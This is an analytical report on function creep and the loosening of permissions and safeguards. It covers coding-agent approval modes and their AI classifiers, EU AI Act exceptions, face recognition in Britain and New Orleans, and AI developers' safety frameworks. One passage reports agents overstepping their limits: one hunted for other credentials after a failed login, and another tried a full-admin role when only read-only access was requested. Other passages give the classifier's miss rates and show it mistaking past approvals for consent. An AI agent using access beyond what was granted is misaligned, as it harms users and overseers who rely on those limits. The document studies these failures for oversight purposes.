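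Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, counted both kinds of error. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

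| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| AI reviewer | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Own rules | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People asked to approve each action blocked most of the unrequested ones and allowed 94 per cent of the necessary ones, so they were not simply giving the same answer every time. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they saw only 18 approval requests, all in plain language.

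The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. When the agent asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The cause was not overly generous rules, since they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "allow" for only ten. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the agent was already under control, although Yan did not test this.

The comparison has some weaknesses. People who chose "never" for a category did not see its requests, so those who answered them may have been more permissive. Late in the study, Yan also recruited people only for the group that wrote rules. And some of the seven actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group approved.

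Yan's study treats each action separately, but an agent can do something forbidden through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Lawmakers faced the same problem with Eurodac. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem in agents, in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, some unsafe and some legitimate. Some saw a conventional prompt, while others also saw how the request connected with the agent's earlier actions.

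### How auto mode decides, and how often it is wrong

Auto mode lets the safest actions through without review, including file searches and edits inside the project. A separate AI model, called a classifier, reviews most of the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations cannot influence it to make a bad decision. The classifier first makes a quick judgement that leans towards blocking. If that judgement is to block, it then reasons through the case.

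Anthropic tested the two checks on 10,000 real actions by its own employees. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless actions, and adding the second check cut this to 0.4 per cent. But the second check also let more dangerous actions through. The share missed rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

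In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the new one. Sweden's government used the 1973 wiretap exception in much the same way.

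Auto mode also narrows some permissions. When a user turns it on, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as one allowing every `python` command, because those commands would otherwise bypass the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

In its earlier post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except for people who had already chosen another default. Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons, but the change weakened one safeguard, because users no longer see most approval requests unless they change the setting.

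Whether auto mode weakened protection overall depends on how carefully people reviewed actions before. The planted test suggests that most did not review them carefully, and Anthropic found the same pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but noted that it missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the planted test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

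Other companies have taken the same approach. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of Codex's 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. OpenAI's Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and Codex had to stop and ask a person about only three. In separate tests, it caught 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which the agent went too far. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports in *Auto-review* that only about 7 per cent of chats in its own Auto-review mode lead to an interruption.

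### Learning permissions from past approvals

Software can predict whether a particular user would allow an action, rather than judge whether the action is safe. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and decide which data it could share in different situations, such as ones involving health or money. They built a model that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of similar people.

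The model predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. With a stricter threshold, it answered only when it was confident. It then got 94.4 per cent of the decisions it answered right, but left 74.1 per cent of all decisions to the user. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the model's accuracy was 66.9 per cent. Adding the answers from one to four earlier requests improved accuracy by 10.8 per cent.

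Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, and Wu and colleagues found that participants often allowed too much or too little. A model that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat those mistakes. If someone approves requests for her contacts out of habit, the model will learn to share them. She will then see fewer prompts and have fewer chances to change her mind. If the software also counts its own automatic approvals as evidence of what she wants, a week of careless choices could lead to a standing permission.

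The stricter threshold might not prevent this, because it returns only uncertain cases to the user, and the model would probably be most confident about approvals from a person who always clicks yes. People in the study had time to think about each question and nothing else to finish, so their answers may reflect their wishes better than the clicks of a developer in the middle of a project. Nobody seems to have measured how such a model affects permissions over months of real use.

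In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also suggest distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of a whole approach. Otherwise, the agent may respond to a refusal by trying something similar.

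### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals had a similar problem long before AI agents. A doctor may urgently need the record of a patient who is not assigned to her, so many record systems let staff override the normal access rules if they give a reason. People often call this "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined how staff used such overrides in a Norwegian hospital system. It found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The logs were also too large to check for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases that explained little, much like "investigation" in the logs of licence plate searches. Røstad and Edsberg proposed using the logs to identify the access that staff regularly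 needed, so that the ordinary rules could provide it.

A rule that is too strict for daily work pushes people towards the broadest exception available. In hospitals that was the emergency override. With coding agents it is bypass mode or a rule that allows every `python` command, so frequent permission prompts can leave an agent with more freedom than fewer prompts would. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were driving its engineers to skip the checks entirely.

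### Where the comparison with surveillance law holds and where it fails

Standing permissions are the closest parallel to surveillance law, since they stay in force after the task they were granted for. The rule for `npm test *` remains after the work on the login page ends, much as San Francisco's clause on existing technology remained after the transition it was meant for. Permissions could expire with the task, but most saved rules for shell commands do not.

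Agents also reuse access that already exists, as police did with licence plate cameras. In one incident Anthropic recorded, an agent failed to log in to a service partway through a task and began searching the computer for other credentials, which might have belonged to a different job. In another, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. These incidents show why a permission that is harmless in one task may be harmful in another. Auto mode now blocks actions like these.

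The comparison fails because the user of an agent sets the limit herself, gains from the wider permission and can withdraw it. Drivers did not choose who could search their movements, and most had no practical way to stop it. In Claude Code, one command lists every rule and the file it comes from, and a change takes effect from the agent's next action. A developer who knowingly lets her own agent act without restriction on her own laptop may be unwise, but by the working test this isn't function creep, because she has openly changed her own limit.

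A user's permission can also affect people who never agreed to it. An agent that reads her email reads what her friends wrote, and one that works on her employer's systems can delete her colleagues' work. Companies can lock the settings so that employees cannot turn on bypass mode or add their own rules.

If a company tells its engineers to review every command, but most of them start using bypass mode and their managers knowingly allow it, this meets the working test for function creep. The published figures do not show how often this happens, because they include the number of sessions in bypass mode but not the number of employers who had forbidden it.

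## Government approvals of AI systems: trials, waivers and exemptions

Someone who runs a coding agent on her own laptop can change its permissions herself, but a hospital or police force often needs somebody else's approval before using an AI system. The approval normally covers a particular use under particular conditions. Function creep can begin when people start using the system for something the approval never covered. Approvals also have exceptions, including trial periods, emergency waivers and exemptions for whole agencies.

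### Intended purpose and substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for policing, border control and education, and safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. The provider, usually the developer, must show that a high-risk system meets requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight before putting it on the market. This check is called a conformity assessment, and for some systems the provider may carry it out itself.

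The assessment covers the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider states this purpose in its own documents, so the company that wants to sell the system also sets the limits on its use.

If the purpose later changes, the old assessment no longer covers the system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) explains that the Act handles this through the idea of a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to the Act's preamble, a system modified in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment. On paper, this is stricter than the GDPR's purpose limitation, which allows compatible new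 purposes.

However, a change that the provider planned and described in the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification. This exception sensibly spares systems that keep learning after their sale from a full reassessment after every update, but it also rewards providers for describing as many changes as they can in advance.

Ferrario gives the example of a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a reassessment. Ferrario sides with the clinicians unless the provider had planned for the changes. The system's purpose has stayed the same, so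 this is not function creep. Function creep would occur if the hospital began using the priority scores to decide which patients to send home early.

### The postponed rules

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those inside products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. In December 2026, a provider that changes a high-risk system's purpose therefore has no duty under the Act to reassess it.

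The European Parliament and the member states' ministers both voted for the delay, so it was an open revision. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had only given itself more time. The Omnibus also tightened the Act in places. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on those that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

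The Act also has an existing-use exception. Under the 2024 text, a system that was on the market before the high-risk rules began to apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, whereas San Francisco's clause on existing technology set no final date.

### Exceptions to the ban on live identification

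The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric features. The ban has exceptions for three kinds of search, but police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing it.

The table compares these exceptions with the emergency derogation in Article 46, which allows the use of a high-risk system before the provider has finished its conformity assessment. The derogation is in the postponed part of the Act.

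| Part | Live identification by police | Emergency derogation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack; or a search for a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure |
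| Who may invoke it | Law enforcement authorities, where national law allows | A market regulator; police and civil protection bodies may start first if the need is urgent |
| What it allows | Confirming the identity of a specifically targeted person | Use of one specific system |
| How long it lasts | As long as the authorisation allows; the Act sets no maximum | A limited period while the provider completes the assessment |
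| What record it leaves | An impact assessment, an entry in an EU database, a notice to two regulators after each use, and annual reports | A notice to the European Commission and other member states |
| Who reviews it | A judge or an independent authority, normally beforehand | The Commission and other member states, which may object within 15 days |

The review of live identification is much stronger than anything in San Francisco's ordinance. Even in an emergency, police must request authorisation within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop at once and delete what they collected. The permitted uses are broader than the search for an abducted child, which most people would accept. They also cover 16 crimes, including environmental crime and sabotage as well as murder and rape, provided that the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

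A larger gap is that the ban covers only law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences and threats to public security. An agency looking for people who have only overstayed a visa, which in many cases is not a crime, could argue that the ban does not apply. Border control areas also fall outside the ban because they do not count as public places. Such a system would still be high-risk, but the rules for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

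### National security and low-risk tasks

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. If an intelligence service lends an exempt system to the police for ordinary crime, the Act formally applies again. Outsiders would have trouble finding out that this had happened, because the agency that lends the system also keeps its use secret. Britain, which is outside the EU, has a similar arrangement. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that even when the British government regulates, it continues to exempt the intelligence agencies from many of the rules.

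Any provider can also exempt a system in one of the listed high-risk areas from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk and does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself and documents it. Systems that profile people do not qualify, which rules out some of the most worrying uses.

The exemption spares small firms from a full assessment of software that only sorts incoming forms. But a tool that first sorted asylum applications by language could later flag doubtful ones, and the provider would have to recognise that the exemption had lapsed. Organisations often judge their own projects leniently. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* reports that British officials concluded that face recognition searches of passport photographs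 were "not high risk", and noted that they had not consulted the data protection regulator.

### Why general-purpose models strain the scheme

An approval tied to a purpose works best for a system that does one thing. For example, a triage system has an obvious purpose, and its provider can test it on patients' records. A large language model can summarise those records, draft letters to the patients and recommend whom to treat first, and its provider may not know which of these tasks a hospital plans to use it for.

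Ferrario's paper applies a philosophical theory under which two artefacts are the same only if they have the same function, operate under the same expectations and meet those expectations equally well. For most high-risk systems, he treats a system's function as equivalent to its intended purpose under the Act, but he warns that this "requires some care" with systems such as large language models.

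He also points out that people can describe a function at different levels of detail, and with a general-purpose model the level chosen largely determines whether a new use counts as a change of purpose. A hospital that moves from summarising notes to ranking patients stays within the intended purpose if that purpose is "to process text", but needs a new assessment if it is "to summarise discharge notes for a doctor to check". The provider chooses the wording, and a broad purpose makes the system easier to sell and is harder to exceed.

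The Act deals with this partly by shifting responsibility. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The hospital would then have to assess a model it did not build and cannot inspect. It would also have to notice that it had changed the purpose, which is not obvious when the change is a few new sentences in a prompt.

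Many products use the same underlying model, and Ferrario argues that the Act contains no test for whether two stand-alone systems are the same at a given moment. If regulators find a serious fault in one product, they cannot easily tell which others should come off the market. A company could also use one product's successful assessment to reassure buyers of another, even if the two do very different jobs.

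Ferrario recommends that providers describe the intended purpose in more precise, testable terms, including for generative systems. This would help regulators compare the stated purpose with what users do, but it would not help much with models that providers sell because customers will find their own uses for them. For those models, the customer's purpose is what matters, so an approval would have to cover the customer's use and not the model.

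### France's Olympic experiment

In April 2023 the French parliament passed a law for the 2024 Paris Olympics that let public authorities and transport operators use software to analyse video from security cameras and drones. The law limited the software to a set list of tasks and allowed the experiment to run until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games. It covered sporting, recreational and cultural events at serious risk, so concerts and Christmas markets could be included from the start.

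A decree listed eight things the software was allowed to detect, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, a person on the ground, dense crowds and people in forbidden areas. The law ruled out face recognition. It also required an independent evaluation. A committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a former senior member of France's highest administrative court, completed the evaluation around the end of 2024.

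The committee found that the software's performance varied considerably with the task, the place and the position of the cameras. The software was good at detecting people in forbidden areas but much worse at detecting abandoned objects. At the national railway company, it raised 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 62 per cent were false and only 21 were useful. It also had difficulty with large crowds, although crowd safety was one of the main arguments for the experiment.

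Michel Barnier, then prime minister, backed wider use in October 2024, before these findings were available. Early in 2025, the government added an extension of the experiment to a bill on transport security, and parliament approved it. In April the Constitutional Council struck the extension down because it had too little to do with the original bill. By then the experiment's legal basis had expired. The government tried again in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The Senate passed that bill in June 2025, with 31 December 2027 as the experiment's new end date.

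The Olympic video analysis experiment was not function creep, because the law stated a limit and the known uses in the official experiment stayed within it. When the government tried to extend the experiment, it asked parliament to change the end date. Calling the measure an Olympic experiment did make it easier to accept, and a bill for another Olympics is an odd place to decide on everyday video analysis in railway stations. But the end date and the government's requests to change it were public.

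### Police face recognition in Britain

Britain let police try live face recognition without a specific law. The software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police first tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, South Wales Police followed in 2017, and the Metropolitan Police announced regular use in January 2020. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The police then wrote more detailed policies and continued using it.

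Statewatch, a civil liberties group, cites 2.2 million faces scanned and 117 arrests in Essex in 2024 and 2025, or about one arrest for every 19,000 faces. In mid-May 2026, the Metropolitan Police used facial recognition cameras at a protest for the first time.

The Home Office emphasises a pilot in Croydon, south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year. Without a comparable area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. The arrest count is also hard to reconcile with Statewatch's figure of 44 arrests across London in the first four months of 2026, unless the two sources counted different things or most of the Croydon arrests came before January.

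Under the working test, the move from trials to regular police use was not clearly function creep. The police called the early deployments trials, which limited them somewhat, and then announced that the trials were over. But the police made that decision themselves, and Parliament never voted on it. If Parliament was entitled to decide, the answer to the test's third question is no.

### From one ferry port to immigration enforcement

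The immigration case is easier to follow because Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that removes people with no right to stay, published its policy in numbered versions. In October 2025, its *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2025) described a "time-limited" proof of concept at one port. Officers would look only for people returning to the country in breach of a deportation order. Two police forces and the Home Office would provide the staff and equipment. The new use was cheap because the equipment already existed, as with licence plate readers.

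The trial took place at Holyhead, where ferries arrive from Dublin. In the first three days, officers scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 people and got no alerts. The watchlist had grown to 4,867 by 27 November, according to *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), and it reached 6,535 in later trials. The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches* reported that the cameras scanned more than 10,000 faces across all the trials and produced two alerts. Officers arrested two people in the most recent trial even though nobody had matched the watchlist, and the Home Office did not explain how the arrests were connected with the cameras.

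The second version of the policy, Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026), appeared in February. Its opening statement of scope dropped the phrase "time-limited" and allowed deployments at a "port or ports". It also added people wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime.

Version 2.3, dated 8 October 2026, went further by including administrative immigration work, where nobody has to be suspected of a crime. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports as safeguards that officers must justify each deployment, must restrict the watchlist and may not take enforcement action on an automated alert alone. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the move from criminal to administrative breaches a difference in kind, the same test Koops uses. Kaelynn Narita of the3million,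 which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could lead officers to stop the wrong people.

On 4 November, the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported plans for much wider use of facial recognition. According to Harkness (2026), *Britain’s facial recognition drive is turning sinister*, cameras in public places and transport hubs would be used to find people who had overstayed their visas. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) said the Home Office was still considering this, and also mentioned public events. Harkness found that by 5 November the department had removed some of the relevant documents from its website.

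This case does not yet fully meet the working test. The first version of the policy limited the time, place and target of use. Within a year, the written permission had exceeded all three limits, but few deployments have been reported, and the cameras at transport hubs are still only planned. If those cameras come into regular use on the basis of these policy documents, the answers to the test will be yes, yes and no. Publishing each version was better than secrecy, but a reader of version 2.3 would have to find the first version to learn how much the policy had changed.

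The first two versions also weaken any limit they contain by providing that the policy "will continue to evolve" to reflect changes in the law, technology and "accepted use". If a practice becomes accepted because officers have been doing it, the policy will change to fit the practice it was supposed to restrain.

A new law could still make this change openly. The Home Office plans a framework for police "and other public bodies", which may include immigration officers, although its announcement focuses on the police. In its consultation response, the civil liberties group Liberty asked for something like the EU model, with a general ban and exceptions that an independent body must authorise. Under the immigration policy, the authorising official need only be a mid-ranking civil servant (Grade 7). But if Parliament copied the EU's wording exactly, searches for visa overstayers might fall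 outside the ban.

### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans police used face recognition through a network they did not own. The city council banned the technology in 2020, then relaxed the ban in 2022 to let police ask a state intelligence centre to search for a particular suspect in a violent crime. Trained examiners had to check any match, and the police had to report their searches to the council. The ordinance did not allow police to use face recognition for general surveillance.

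Project NOLA is a private nonprofit run by a former police officer. It operates thousands of cameras in the area, more than 200 of which could recognise faces. From early 2023, its software compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent alerts with a location to officers' phones. Douglas MacMillan and Aaron Schaffer revealed this in the Washington Post in May 2025 and linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests, none of which appeared in the reports that the police had to send the council.

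The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department checked whether they were lawful. After the story appeared, the council considered a draft ordinance that would allow live face recognition.

This is the clearest case of function creep among the government approvals. The council had set a limit, and the police exceeded it for about two years without the council deciding on the change or knowing its extent. The exception in the 2022 ordinance did not directly cause this, because the alerts never went through the approved procedure. Access to a network that the city neither owned nor controlled made the alerts possible, as with the Union Square cameras in San Francisco. A later ordinance could count as open revision, but the use in 2023 and 2024 would still be function creep.

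### Waivers for high-impact AI in the US government

American federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such AI, agencies must test it and complete an impact assessment. They must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place.

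An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and reassess it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots of limited size and length have a separate exemption, but they should still follow the practices where practicable.

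The record and the yearly reassessment are good features. The trigger is weaker, because an agency that wants to use a system is likely to regard its operations as critical, and the officer who decides works for that agency. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

Agencies have disclosed delays more clearly than waivers. Their 2024 inventories listed more than 200 AI uses affecting rights or safety that had extra time to comply under an earlier memorandum. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that immigration officers had used on the street since the previous spring. The inventory classed the app as high-impact and already deployed, but ICE had not finished its impact assessment. The transition year had some months left, so the agency may not have needed a waiver.

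A waiver removes a safeguard without changing the system's purpose, so if an agency renewed a waiver every year, that would be safeguard rollback more than function creep. By the working test, Mobile Fortify is not a clear case of function creep either, because the safeguards set conditions on how an agency uses a system without limiting what the system may be used for.

### What trials and exemptions are good for

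Governments often cannot know whether a system works until they try it outside a laboratory. A trial in France showed that software that could detect a person in a forbidden area was poor at finding abandoned bags. A hearing would not have established this, and a city that read the committee's report could avoid buying the software for that purpose. An outright ban would have left salespeople and campaigners to argue about how well the software worked without evidence from a trial.

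The case for urgent use is just as strong. In May 2025, ten men escaped from a New Orleans jail, and Project NOLA's cameras helped the authorities find one of them in the French Quarter within hours. A six-month assessment would take too long in such a case. The EU's exceptions allow similar urgent use, with a judge checking the decision within about a day.

Neither argument supports everything that happened in these cases. A jail escape justifies a search for the escaped prisoners, but not two years of undisclosed alerts. A trial helps people decide what to do next only if it tests the use they have in mind and they wait for its results. The French government did not wait for the results of its trial.

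Holyhead does not meet the second criterion. Even if neither of the two alerts in the trials was false, the true rate of false alerts could still be as high as about three in 10,000, because only 10,000 faces were scanned. That rate might produce one false alert every few sailings at a ferry port, but it could produce 30 a day at a railway station with 100,000 daily passengers. A watchlist of visa overstayers would also probably be far longer than 6,535 names, and longer watchlists tend to produce more false alerts.

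## AI developers' rules for releasing models

Companies that build general-purpose AI models mostly decide for themselves when to release them, whereas a hospital or police force may need outside approval before using an AI system. The largest developers have written rules for this decision, called safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. California and the European Union now also have legal requirements for the most advanced models. OpenAI (2026) covers these requirements in a separate document and describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

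### How a safety framework works

A safety framework describes dangerous abilities a model might develop, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards each one requires. For example, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

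OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Staff write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, an internal safety group advises, and the company's leadership decides.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in force since July. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic publishes a partly redacted Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to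 do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to create a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that its developer should have a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers. It aspires to meet the stricter industry recommendations but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

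### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, AINews reported in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. According to OpenAI's announcement of this clause, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

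The clause has a reasonable basis, because a filter on OpenAI's model protects few people if anyone can already download another model that explains how to make a weapon. But keeping safeguards stronger than a competitor's is easy if the competitor has almost none.

Anthropic's exception, which concerns what it calls marginal risk, lets the company go ahead even if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, partly on the grounds that its models add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Unlike most exceptions, this one increases the approval needed. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

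Extra approval doesn't remove one weakness in the argument. Four companies might each be willing to wait if the other three did, but if each points to the others and concludes that its own model makes little difference, all four go ahead and the total risk stays high.

| Part | OpenAI's competitor clause | Anthropic's marginal-risk argument | Anthropic's power to amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Industry-wide risk is high, but Anthropic judges its own share relatively low | None needed |
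| Who may invoke it | OpenAI | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with approval from the board and the Trust | The same two officers propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust |
| What it allows | Weaker safeguards in the affected area | Development or release despite high overall risk | Any change to the policy |
| How long it lasts | No set end | No set end, but a new Risk Report is due within six months | Until the next amendment |
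| What record it leaves | A public acknowledgement | A published analysis, with possible redactions | The new text and a list of changes, published by the day it takes effect |
| Who reviews it | OpenAI | The board and the Trust, and outside experts in some cases | The board |

Anthropic has promised to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its safeguards match theirs.

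These promises leave out the most likely situation, in which a competitor with weak or unknown safeguards is close behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it has not promised to.

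Anthropic's officers also have considerable discretion over the thresholds. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the company says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

### What Anthropic changed between 2023 and 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy tied each level of capability to a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

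The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy loosened some rules that the company had found hard to follow. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so staff would not have to rush. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help now led to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify them. The new version also added a threshold for a model's ability to do AI research.

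In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built a model at the level below. In mid-May, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect models against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal one. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic called the May change, a few words in a footnote, "a minor revision". It argued that outsiders were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its filters than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal one anyway. This may be right, but the change rolled back a safeguard, because the older text would have set a higher standard for Opus 4. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic would have met that standard in time.

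The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced an unconditional promise with separate company plans and industry recommendations. Until then, Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)). Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

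Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic changed the rule to avoid a particular restriction, because crossing the threshold would have required it to write an analysis of the risks from misaligned models, and it had already published a similar report on Opus 4.6. A stronger objection to the change is that version 3.0 removed the promise to pause when competitors are close, which is when such a promise is most useful.

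Later versions tightened some rules and loosened others. In April, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The July version requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something, but it also narrowed the threshold for automated research, which is now met only if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace. If the overall pace stays level, the threshold is not met, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

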